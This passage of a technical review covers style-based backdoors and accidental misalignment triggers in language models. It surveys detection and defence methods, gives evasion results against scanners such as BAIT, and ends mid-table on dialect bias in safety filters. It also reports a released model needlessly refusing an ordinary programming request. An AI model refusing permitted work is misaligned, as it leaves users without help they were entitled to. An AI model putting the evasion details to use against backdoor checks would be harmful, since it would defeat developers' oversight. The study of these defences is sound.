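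Reporting the templated questions separately would help, but ten are too few. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 56%. If the true rate is 20%, the tester needs 14 templated questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That requires 1,400 questions in total if templated questions still make up 1% of the test. At the 0.41% failure rate that remained after benign training, the tester would need about 730 questions with the cue.

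A tester could expose the gap by asking every question in both formats, but would first have to think of the right format. Dubiński and colleagues consider that unlikely unless the tester knows the bad training data. A developer can at least list the formats in its own data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't.

Released models have accidental links of this sort too, like the one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 dispute a correct sum. Murray and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a list of plain if-then statements, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, and it replied with Python code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Most of the failures they examined still occurred when the phrasing changed slightly, so they were not one-off mistakes. However, unnecessary code and refusals are much less serious than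 broad misalignment.

### Whether "trigger" is the right word

The word "trigger" describes the effect a feature of the prompt has on the model's behaviour, so it applies to the Python string even though nobody chose that string as a cue. A tester with only the finished model can't tell whether anyone intended the effect.

The effect is gradual, which is more of a difficulty. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried many system prompts on small Qwen models that had learned to give harmful advice under a prompt calling them malicious. The smaller of the two models averaged 1.2% misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt, although some of that increase may come from the model simply obeying a prompt that asks for malice. Prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the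 rate, but less direct wording generally had a weaker effect.

The strength of a cue depended on more than its wording. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during training. In the smaller model, the similarity between these states had a correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the prompt as a cue, while text similarity had a correlation of 0.67. In a separate experiment on models that had learned to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for internal states and −0.24 for text. Li and colleagues found that questions drew worse answers after training if the original model represented them more like the training data. But this measure did not predict the effect of paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens to it, and random tokens alone could change how harmful the answers were by more than 50 points on a 100-point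 scale.

Saxena argues that this gradual response distinguishes accidental cues from classical backdoors, which stop working if a single character of the trigger changes. This is true of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, but planted style triggers also work gradually. The angry-sentence backdoor reacted to sentences that were not in its training data, and the legal-style one misfired when customers wrote in a polite, formal style. Styles and formats therefore produce a gradual response whether or not somebody planted them as triggers.

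The word "trigger" can mislead because it suggests a single feature that a developer could find and block. In GPT-4o, the Python string, the web-application code, the fill-in template and the note about a programmer all brought misalignment back, so blocking one would leave the others. The word fits the models trained on mixed data reasonably well, since they behaved almost perfectly without a cue and the original model didn't react to the cue. It fits GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone much less well, because that model gave misaligned answers to 20% of plain questions, and blocking every code template would not have changed those answers.

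## Screening inputs for style triggers

A developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still screen training data before training or prompts before the model answers. Cheng and colleagues call this sample inspection, as opposed to inspection of the model itself. They add that researchers working on defences have concentrated on text classifiers and neglected generative models, so many of the results below come from classifiers.

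### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict. The scoring model gives each of the text's n tokens a probability P based on the tokens before it, and

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Suppose the tokens of a four-token question have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is (1/0.001)^(1/4) = 5.6. An attacker then inserts a meaningless token with a probability of 0.00001. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to (1/0.00000001)^(1/5) = 39.8, and a filter with a threshold of 20 catches it. In a 100-token message that also starts at 5.6, the same token raises the perplexity only to 6.2, so one odd word can easily go undetected in a long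 text.

A style trigger doesn't need improbable tokens. After "I pray", for example, "thee" is a fairly likely next word. Wei and colleagues measured the perplexity of their triggers with LLaMA-3.1. Instructions in the step-by-step style averaged 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the original instructions, so the styled text was more predictable on average. A perplexity filter strict enough to reject a text at the step-by-step average would also reject one at the average for the original instructions.

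LLaMA-3.1 both wrote and scored the restyled instructions, and a model can probably predict its own writing easily, so another scoring model might show a smaller gap. But *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* reports a similar effect when GPT-3.5 wrote the biblical texts and GPT-2 scored them. The biblical versions had lower average perplexity than the originals in all four datasets, by 16 points for news stories and 2,871 points for offensive posts. A perplexity filter on the offensive posts would mostly remove the originals. However, rewriting news stories in Generation Z slang raised their perplexity by 21 points.

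Perplexity filters may have worked better against the first style attacks. Those attacks used restyling software called STRAP, and Wei and colleagues found that its biblical, poetic and Shakespearean texts had much higher perplexity than those from LLaMA-3.1. A defender could also reject text with unusually low perplexity, but that would also block form letters and messages polished with a chatbot.

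### Removing outlier words

ONION, a 2021 method from a team that overlaps with that of *Hidden Killer*, tests each word separately. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) and *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) describe the procedure:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with a language model, originally GPT-2.
2. Leave out one word at a time and compute the perplexity pᵢ of the rest.
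3. Give each word the score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. A high score means that the text is more fluent without the word.
4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and pass the remaining text to the model.

In the five-token example above, the meaningless token scores 39.8 − 5.6 = 34.2. The token with a probability of 0.5 scores −44.3, because removing it gives the improbable token more weight in the average. Defenders usually set the threshold by deciding how much clean text they are willing to flag by mistake. *RAP* (2021), for instance, tests ONION with allowances of 0.5% to 5%.

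Wei and colleagues counted a text as detected if at least one word exceeded the threshold. The ranges below cover two datasets and two scoring models.

| Trigger | Texts that ONION flagged |
|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 1.5–3.0% |
| Rare word | 78.5–83.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 8.0–10.0% |
| Biblical | 0% |
| Legal | 0–0.5% |
| Step-by-step | 0–1.0% |
| Poetry | 0–6.5% |
| Shakespearean | 0.5–6.5% |
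| Informal | 1.5–11.0% |

ONION flagged biblical and legal text less often than clean text. In the earlier question about Peru, which begins "Tell me, I pray thee, which city is chief over the land", deleting "thee" makes the sentence less fluent, so the word gets a low score. Even if ONION did delete it, "I pray" and "chief over the land" would still sound like scripture. The fixed sentence also mostly goes undetected because its words fit well together. Informal text may be flagged more often because slang and unusual spellings sometimes stand out individually, but they also stand out in ordinary messages from people who write that way.

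The emotional trigger gave a similar result. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* reports that ONION flagged 3.5% to 5.8% of emotional texts, about the same as for clean text. After ONION deleted the suspicious words, the backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary text varies widely between studies. With the threshold used against the emotional trigger, accuracy on news stories and questions fell by at most a few points. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), ONION lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.3% to 56.2%, not far above guessing. The threshold may explain much of the difference. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the threshold to zero for unfamiliar datasets, so any word counts as suspicious if removing it makes the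 text even slightly more fluent.

### Rewriting prompts in neutral prose

A defender can rewrite every prompt before it reaches the model instead of trying to detect triggers. The rewriting program either paraphrases the prompt or translates it into another language and back (back-translation). Both methods change the prompt much more than Unicode normalisation does.

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording, so it should weaken a style trigger but not a trigger that lies in the meaning. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write code for computer chips, one possible trigger is the word "security", and a faithful paraphrase of a request for a security feature has to keep that idea. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate to zero in only 2 of 18 combinations of model, attack and test set, and GPT-5 sometimes kept the trigger words when it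 rewrote a request. *IMBERT* (2023) reports that back-translation often drops nonsense words but keeps inserted sentences, and those sentences still triggered the backdoor about 99% of the time.

The clearest success against a style trigger comes from a control experiment in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. Removing the emotion from instructions stopped the payload completely, and the share of answers that closely matched the reference answers changed by no more than two percentage points. But the experimenters knew that emotion was the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only ask for a rewrite in neutral prose, which may not remove the features that activate the payload.

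Less targeted rewriting has left much of the signal in place, as with the sentence-structure trigger in *Hidden Killer* and the language-order trigger of Zheng and colleagues. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), back-translation lowered the success rate of a word-substitution trigger by 25 points and that of an attack with no explicit trigger by 10.

Tests of untargeted rewriting against biblical or legal style triggers in generative models are hard to find. The stylometry results described earlier suggest that such rewriting would remove some of the style, but not reliably enough to disable a backdoor.

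The loss of accuracy is better documented, although these experiments used inserted words or phrases as triggers. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, back-translation through French cut attack success on film reviews from 100% to 42.2% and accuracy from 95.3% to 85.8%. In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) translated comments into German and back. Attack success fell from 99.2% to 43.4%, while accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 79.9%. Processing 5,000 comments took 142 minutes, or about 1.7 seconds each. Current language models probably distort the meaning less than these translation programs did.

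Rewriting an input can also introduce a style. According to *Kallima* (2022), back-translated text tends to be more formal than the original, because translation programs learn mostly from formal text such as news and Wikipedia. The paper uses this formality as a trigger. If an attacker has chosen legal English as the trigger, back-translation could therefore make an ordinary complaint formal enough to set off the backdoor.

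Rewriting inputs in a neutral style would remove information that some requests depend on, such as the tone of an email that a user wants checked for rudeness. It would also erase users' dialects. An alternative is to give the model both versions and compare its answers. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* describes such a method, which flags an input if rewriting it changes the answer a lot. This at least doubles the computation, and a general measure of similarity could miss a single link added at the end of a long answer.

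### Recognising styles in training data

A developer who suspects a particular style can train a classifier to find it in the training data. This requires a list of styles to look for and sample texts in each. Conspicuous styles should be fairly easy to detect, since BERT recognised nearly all of the film reviews that STRAP had rewritten in a biblical style.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and written in biblical prose. A style classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 95 poisoned examples and 495 clean ones, few enough to check by hand. Now suppose the trigger is legal English, which 2,000 of the clean examples also use. Even a perfect style classifier would flag 2,100 examples, only 100 of them poisoned. Deleting them all would leave no legal English in the fine-tuning data.

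When the style is common, the developer has to look for something else that the poisoned examples share. A hundred answers that end with the same link are easy to find, whatever the style of the questions. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* looks for unusually similar answers. A hundred favourable reviews with correct labels would be much harder to find, because nothing is wrong with any of them individually.

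A developer who has already identified the trigger style can add examples to the training data instead of deleting any. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* proposes REACT, which adds texts in that style with labels other than the attacker's and then retrains the classifier. With 80 such texts for every 100 poisoned ones, the success rate of a biblical trigger fell from 99.9% to 4.8% on offensive posts, but only from 96.7% to 50.7% on film reviews. REACT needs several examples of the attack, so it can only repair a model after someone has noticed the attack.

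### Clustering the training data

Clustering doesn't require the developer to name a style. CUBE, a clustering method, groups the training examples under each label by how a model represents them internally, then removes groups that stand apart from the main one. The table shows how often backdoors still worked after CUBE filtered the data. The rows with about 350 poisoned examples come from You and Lowd, and the others from *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*.

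| Trigger style | Task | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, after CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | Offensive posts | About 60 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Biblical | Toxic statements | About 70 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Biblical | Film reviews | About 70 | 96.7% | 55.5% |
| Biblical | Film reviews | About 350 | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Biblical | News topics | About 1,080 | 99.9% | 17.6% |
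| Tweets | Film reviews | About 350 | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Old-fashioned diction only | Film reviews | About 350 | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| Informal language and slang only | Film reviews | About 350 | 97.3% | 38.9% |

CUBE worked much better on broad styles than on single attributes of them, probably because a broad style sets the poisoned texts further apart from the rest. The number of poisoned examples also seems to matter. CUBE failed or only partly worked with 60 or 70 biblical examples, perhaps because so few texts don't form a clear group. But the tasks and rewriting models also differed, and the number of examples can't explain every failure. A sports commentator's style still worked as a trigger 72.5% of the time on news stories, despite about 1,080 poisoned examples.

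The emotional trigger fits this pattern. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* reports that CUBE found none of 55 poisoned questions. The paper attributes this to too much overlap between emotional and clean texts, but its plots show emotional instructions well separated from neutral ones inside Llama 2. The signal may therefore have been present, but in too few examples for CUBE to detect. CUBE also failed against a sentence-structure trigger in the same dataset, removing 15% of the clean questions and none of the poisoned ones.

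Clustering can remove clean examples and keep poisoned ones when the trigger style is also common in clean data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* describes a method that sorts examples into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned. Suppose 1,000 examples share a label, and 350 of them are poisoned and written in legal English. If the 650 clean examples are all in plain English, the method removes the poison. But if 300 of the clean examples are also in legal English, the legal cluster has 650 examples and the plain one has 350. The method then removes the clean plain-English examples and keeps all the poison.

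### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Meaningless words in short texts, and clumsy machine rewriting | Fluent text in almost any style | Slang, misspellings and other text that is hard to predict |
| ONION | Rare inserted words | Inserted sentences, and styles that affect many words | Ordinary accuracy, severely in some tests |
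| Neutral rewriting | Styles that the rewriting program is told to remove | Triggers that lie in the meaning, and any style that survives | Accuracy, speed, and requests that depend on style |
| Style classifier | Rare styles that the developer has thought of | Every other style | Honest text in the same style, including dialect |
| Clustering | Broad styles in several hundred examples or more | Subtle styles, and small numbers of examples | Unusual clean text, or most of the clean text if the trigger style is common |

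## Testing a model for a hidden style trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to screen and wants to find any backdoor before users send prompts. They can search the model for the payload, inspect its weights and internal activity, train it to name its own trigger, or compare its answers to the same requests written in different styles. Researchers have tested several of these checks only on fixed trigger phrases, and checks that detect those may not detect style triggers.

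### Searching for the payload

Older scanners for text classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger. They treat each label in turn as the attacker's possible target and search for words that make the classifier assign that label to ordinary text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* that this is impractical for a generative model because the target could be almost any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets. A style trigger adds another difficulty because it has no particular words to reconstruct.

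BAIT searches for the payload instead, an approach called target inversion. It takes advantage of the fact that many attacks use the same payload in every poisoned example. As in the BadStyle attack, a model trained on such examples finds the rest of the payload easy to predict once it has written the first word, whatever the prompt. The scan works as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and add the token to each prompt as the start of the answer.
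2. Find the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts, add it to all of them, and repeat for up to 20 tokens. Give up early if the model is too uncertain.
3. Average these probabilities to get a score for the sequence.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the payload begins with "Visit". In a poisoned model, the next four tokens might have average probabilities of 0.93, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, for a score of 0.97. In a clean model, the words after "Visit" depend on the question, so the score might be 0.3.

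In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger averaged 0.61. Nearly all the triggers here were fixed words or sentences, but Wei and colleagues later ran BAIT on their style triggers. They trained and scanned ten models for each combination of four base models and nine triggers, then repeated the experiment after an easy change to the training data.

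| Trigger | Models | Payload found | Payload found after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six styles | 240 | 92% | 27% |
| Meaningless word | 40 | 80% | 35% |
| Fixed sentence | 40 | 95% | 43% |
| Plain paraphrase | 40 | 98% | 50% |
| All nine | 360 | 91% | 32% |

Backdoors triggered by a style were no harder for BAIT to detect than those triggered by a fixed phrase, because its scan doesn't depend on the trigger. But the change to the data hid most of the payloads from BAIT, while average attack success fell by at most 3.4 percentage points on any of the four base models. Evasion had looked much harder when BAIT's developers tried it themselves. They succeeded only after altering 40% of the training examples, which lowered the model's normal performance by about a third.

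BAIT also raises false alarms. It flagged an unmodified LLaMA-3.1 model because the model had memorised a standard line of code that appears at the top of many web pages. A high score therefore shows only that the model completes some text very reliably, and someone still has to judge whether that text is malicious.

BAIT did less well in other tests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own models with a fixed-phrase trigger, and it found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families. On a fourth family, the scan did not finish within 24 hours. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by prompt length, so its success with styles doesn't extend to every trigger without fixed words.

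BAIT's larger limitation is that it needs a payload with fixed wording. The code-format backdoor of Tran and colleagues has no such payload, because the security flaw it introduces looks different in every program. A model that insults speakers of a dialect has none either, because it can word the insults in countless ways.

### Recovering the poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no fixed payload and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often outputs training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour.

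Bullwinkel and colleagues' method detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and five of six backdoored to write insecure code, with no false alarms among the clean models. All of these backdoors used fixed phrases as triggers, and the study does not cover variable triggers.

The automatic part of this scan would probably miss a style trigger. Restyled examples may have few long strings in common. The scanner also looks for a block of trigger tokens that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, whereas a style runs through the whole prompt. A person reading the recovered text could still notice if many examples were in biblical prose and ended with the same link. The study did not test this.

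### Inspecting the weights

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *CLIBE* to check for triggers without fixed words, at a time when most style triggers were in text classifiers. CLIBE makes small changes to the model's weights, rather than its input, until the model gives a chosen label to a few texts that it would normally label differently. It then tests the changed model on more texts.

In a clean model, the adjustment should work mainly on the texts used to find it. In a poisoned model, it tends to work on other texts too, because it activates normally dormant parts of the network that lead to the attacker's label. A consistent shift towards one label therefore suggests a backdoor.

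Zeng and colleagues tested their detection method on three triggers: the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*, the style trigger from LISM, and machine-written continuations of a text. The average AUC across four classification tasks was above 0.95. Some of the classifiers may have learned patterns left by the rewriting software rather than the style, but this matters little for detection because either would leave a backdoor to find. They also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a backdoor. They extended the method to text generators altered to write toxic text, such as GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion weights and is far smaller than current chat models.

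Khilar's study, the source of the Lima and Quito example, recovers part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated, clean fine-tuned models rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore standardises each token's score against its scores in several clean fine-tuned models, much as Burrows's Delta standardises word frequencies.

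The token with the highest standardised score was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger from it without making the backdoor less effective. Also, none of the models had much more than a billion weights.

Khilar tested no style triggers. If the trigger were biblical prose, the method might return "thee", which would be a good clue. Legal or step-by-step English depends more on how common words are combined, and Khilar notes that the method works least well on triggers made of common tokens.

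Weight inspection generally becomes less reliable as models get larger. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the same trend in TrojAI, a research programme that US intelligence ran for several years. They conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or context.

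### Pruning

Pruning is an attempt to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* removes attention heads, the units in a network that pass information between tokens, because heads that contribute little on clean text may carry the backdoor. Although the title refers to LLMs, the experiments used BERT, trained to classify film reviews. The table shows how often the classifier still labelled negative reviews as positive when they contained the trigger.

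| Treatment | Style trigger | Sentence-structure trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuning with larger weight updates | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| Best of six pruning methods | 28.1% | 31.7% |

Fine-tuning with larger weight updates worked about as well as pruning. The last two rows differ by less than the variation between training runs, although pruning preserved accuracy on ordinary reviews slightly better.

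The remaining errors may not all come from the backdoor. In the 2022 re-evaluation of backdoor attacks described earlier, an unpoisoned BERT gave the attacker's label to 25% of restructured film reviews. If that figure applies here, pruning cut the backdoor's contribution from about 17 percentage points to 7. The pruning study includes no unpoisoned classifier, so this is only a rough comparison.

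### Tracing a Latin phrase inside a model

Two 2026 studies traced a trigger's path through a generative model. Both used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. When a prompt contains a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French. The studies' findings appear to conflict on whether the backdoor uses the model's normal mechanisms for French.

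Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters to find which attention heads matter most when a Latin trigger phrase makes a model switch from English to French. They gave the model English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They used a similar test, with French text and no trigger, to find the heads that normally encode the output language.

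Lasnier and colleagues then compared the top ten heads from each test, for the French trigger and for one that switches the output to German. Between three and six of the ten were the same, far more than chance would produce. They conclude that the backdoor reuses existing language components. The evidence is stronger for German, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

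*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examined only the model with 8 billion weights. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish ordinary French from English, then applied the probes to English text that ended with the trigger. The probes classified the text as English through much of the second half of the network, and clearly as French only at the last layer. But overwriting the model's internal state at the final token prevented the switch to French no matter which layer the researchers overwrote, so the trigger's signal was present throughout.

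The two findings are compatible because one concerns which components help to produce French, while the other concerns whether the model's internal state resembles ordinary French in the process. In the model that both teams studied, the most prominent shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes missed the signal in layers 17 to 26. The trigger's signal can therefore take an unfamiliar form in the middle layers and still use the model's normal language components near the output. The later study also presents its last-layer result as confirmation of the earlier study.

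A detector that checked the middle layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor, but one that monitored the language heads might catch it. Neither team built such a detector, and findings from a nine-token phrase may not apply to a style trigger. Language models represent style in all text, so a style trigger's signal could be harder to distinguish from normal processing.

### Asking the model for its trigger

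A poisoned model usually can't name its own trigger, because learning that a phrase leads to bad behaviour doesn't teach it to work backwards from the behaviour to the phrase. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to train this ability in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They first trained poisoned models on the same data with questions and answers reversed, which barely helped. They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and they added it to ten prompts and rewarded the model based on how often the bad behaviour appeared.

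The method worked well on five fixed triggers. The overlap between the proposed trigger and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from near 0 to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped after a short period of training. The fifth model kept proposing other phrases that also made it write insecure code.

Several requirements limit the method's use for style triggers:

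- The tester must already know the payload in order to reward the model for producing it.
- The reversed examples came from the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a model doesn't have. Reinforcement learning failed without this step.
- The reward favours short triggers. If two proposals always work, one of 20 tokens earns about three quarters as much as one of a single token.
- The test adds the proposed words to a prompt. A model that correctly proposed "biblical prose" would earn nothing unless those two words happened to activate the backdoor.

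A tester could solve the last problem by having software rewrite the prompts in each proposed style. None of the five experiments did this.

### Comparing answers to the same request

A paired-style audit is the most direct test for a style trigger, and it requires no access to the weights. The tester writes each request in plain English and in several other styles, gives each version to the model in a new conversation, and compares the answers. The rewrites should keep any hazardous words, because softer vocabulary alone can weaken refusals. One version should be a plain paraphrase made with the same software as the other rewrites, to check whether the model reacts to machine-written text. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which style each request used.

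Suppose a tester puts 500 harmful requests to a model in plain English and in legal English. The model gives unsafe answers to 5 of the plain versions (1%) and 25 of the legal ones (5%):

| | Legal version safe | Legal version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version safe** | 473 | 22 |
| **Plain version unsafe** | 2 | 3 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one version drew an unsafe answer and the other didn't. If style made no difference, these 24 pairs should split about evenly. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

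(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 2)² / (22 + 2) = 16.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With so few discordant pairs, calculating the probability exactly, as for coin tosses, is safer. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 is about 0.00004. The tester can also read all 24 pairs to check for scoring errors and rewrites that changed the meaning.

The number of requests needed depends on D, the expected share of discordant pairs, and d, the difference the tester wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is approximately

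n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

If the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, d is 0.04. If failures in the two versions are independent, D is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059, and the tester needs about 290 requests. If every request that fails in plain English also fails in the other style, D is 0.04 and about 190 requests are enough.

Testing more styles increases the risk of a false alarm. With 20 styles, the tester can divide the 5% risk by 20, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 and the number of requests needed to about 550. The model then has to answer 11,000 styled prompts and 550 plain ones.

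Strong triggers take far fewer prompts to find. If a backdoor works on 60% of prompts in its style, the chance that ten such prompts all fail to trigger it is about 1 in 10,000. A tester could therefore start with ten requests in each of 100 styles, or 1,000 prompts, and save the larger samples for suspicious results and weaker effects. The requests must also give the payload a chance to appear, since a backdoor that adds database flaws to code won't show up in answers to questions about history.

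If the original model is available, the tester should give it the same prompts to distinguish a trigger from ordinary sensitivity to style. The invented rates of unsafe answers below show how to interpret the results.

| Original, plain | Original, styled | Downloaded, plain | Downloaded, styled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 60% | A style trigger, planted or accidental |
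| 1% | 30% | 1% | 30% | Sensitivity that the original model already had |
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 30% | A general loss of refusals during fine-tuning |

### Which styles to try first

No audit can cover every style, because features of style can be combined in too many ways. If a text can vary in ten ways, such as dialect, tone and punctuation, with five options for each, there are nearly ten million combinations. Testing each combination with ten requests would take almost 100 million answers.

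The tester may not have to find the exact style. The angry-sentence backdoor also responded to angry text that was not in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger phrase activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. But some triggers are much narrower, such as the sequence of three languages that stopped working when one of them changed. If an audit finds no trigger, that result therefore applies only to the styles tested and, with less certainty, to similar ones.

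The choice of styles should depend on how the model will be used:

- **Styles that users already write in.** These include dialects, formal complaints and common code formats. A trigger in one of these would activate most often. Real messages are better than machine-written imitations, which may lack the features that the model learned.
- **Formats from the fine-tuning data.** Templates and output instructions are the likeliest accidental triggers, as the research on conditional misalignment shows. Someone who downloads a model can at least try the formats in its documentation.
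- **Styles from published attacks.** The six BadStyle triggers and the hostile, cold, excited and humble tones are inexpensive to test. They matter most when outsiders can send the model text, as with support tickets.
- **Rare but recognisable styles.** Biblical and Shakespearean English suit an attacker because ordinary users seldom activate them by accident.

An attacker who knows which styles testers check can pick a different one, so testers should keep part of their list private and change it between audits.

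## What style-based defences cost dialect speakers

A filter that treats unusual style in incoming prompts as suspicious will probably make more mistakes with people whose everyday writing is unusual to the model, including many dialect speakers. These mistakes affect users, whereas mistakes in an audit done before anyone uses the model mainly waste the tester's time.

Direct measurements of this effect in backdoor defences are hard to find. The tests of perplexity filters, ONION and clustering described earlier give one error rate for all ordinary text, which could hide a much higher rate for dialect. Most of the evidence below comes from safety filters, which look for harmful content instead of triggers. A safety filter learns to recognise harm from labelled examples, whereas a perplexity filter flags any rare text, so the two may misjudge dialect for different reasons and to different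 degrees.

### How training leaves dialect out

Dialect is unusual input for a language model partly because the training data contain so little of it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to search 12 collections of pre-training text for African American English (AAE). It found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of them, and in 0.0009% of a collection restricted to educational pages. The true shares may be even lower, because three native AAE speakers who checked a sample of the flagged texts found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

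Filtering causes part of the shortage. C4, a widely used collection, leaves out any page that contains a word on a block list. *Data Caricatures* reports that this removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those classified as AAE. More recent filters use a model to score each text for quality, toxicity or language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters on web pages in AAE and in standard English, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAE pages. Some of the 16 score text by its perplexity, as some backdoor defences do.

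Simply keeping more of these pages would not solve the problem. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker, and some were company posts imitating the dialect. They also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts inappropriate for a model to produce.

Removing a dialect from the fine-tuning data could also make that dialect a better trigger. A backdoor is easier to learn when few clean examples share the trigger's style, as Chen and colleagues found with rare verb tenses. If the only AAE in a fine-tuning set comes from the attacker, the set has no examples that teach the model to answer AAE normally.

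Later stages of training can favour standard English too. Many developers train a reward model to score answers as human raters would, then train the chatbot towards high scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on pairs of better and worse answers, in standard English and in AAE produced by fixed translation rules. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model preferred a refusal when a question asking for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the question was in AAE.

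All 17 models also scored the standard English answers higher than their AAE translations. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, only six models favoured standard English, while nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. The translations may therefore have scored lower because they were awkward, since AAE speakers had rated text produced by one set of translation rules as only moderately natural. This comparison is also imperfect, because the models scored the human-written texts without an accompanying question, which is not how developers normally use these models.

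### How dialect came to count as offensive

Safety filters learn from text that people have labelled, so they can learn the labellers' misjudgments. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.42 between African American English (AAE) and the label "offensive" in a set of about 25,000 tweets. A classifier trained on these labels marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-associated English (87.5%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

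Sap and colleagues then tested whether giving annotators more information would change how they labelled AAE tweets. Three groups labelled the same 1,351 tweets. The first saw only the text, the second also saw a software estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. The instructions for the second and third groups explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The table shows how often annotators marked AAE tweets as offensive.

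| What annotators saw | Offensive to someone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
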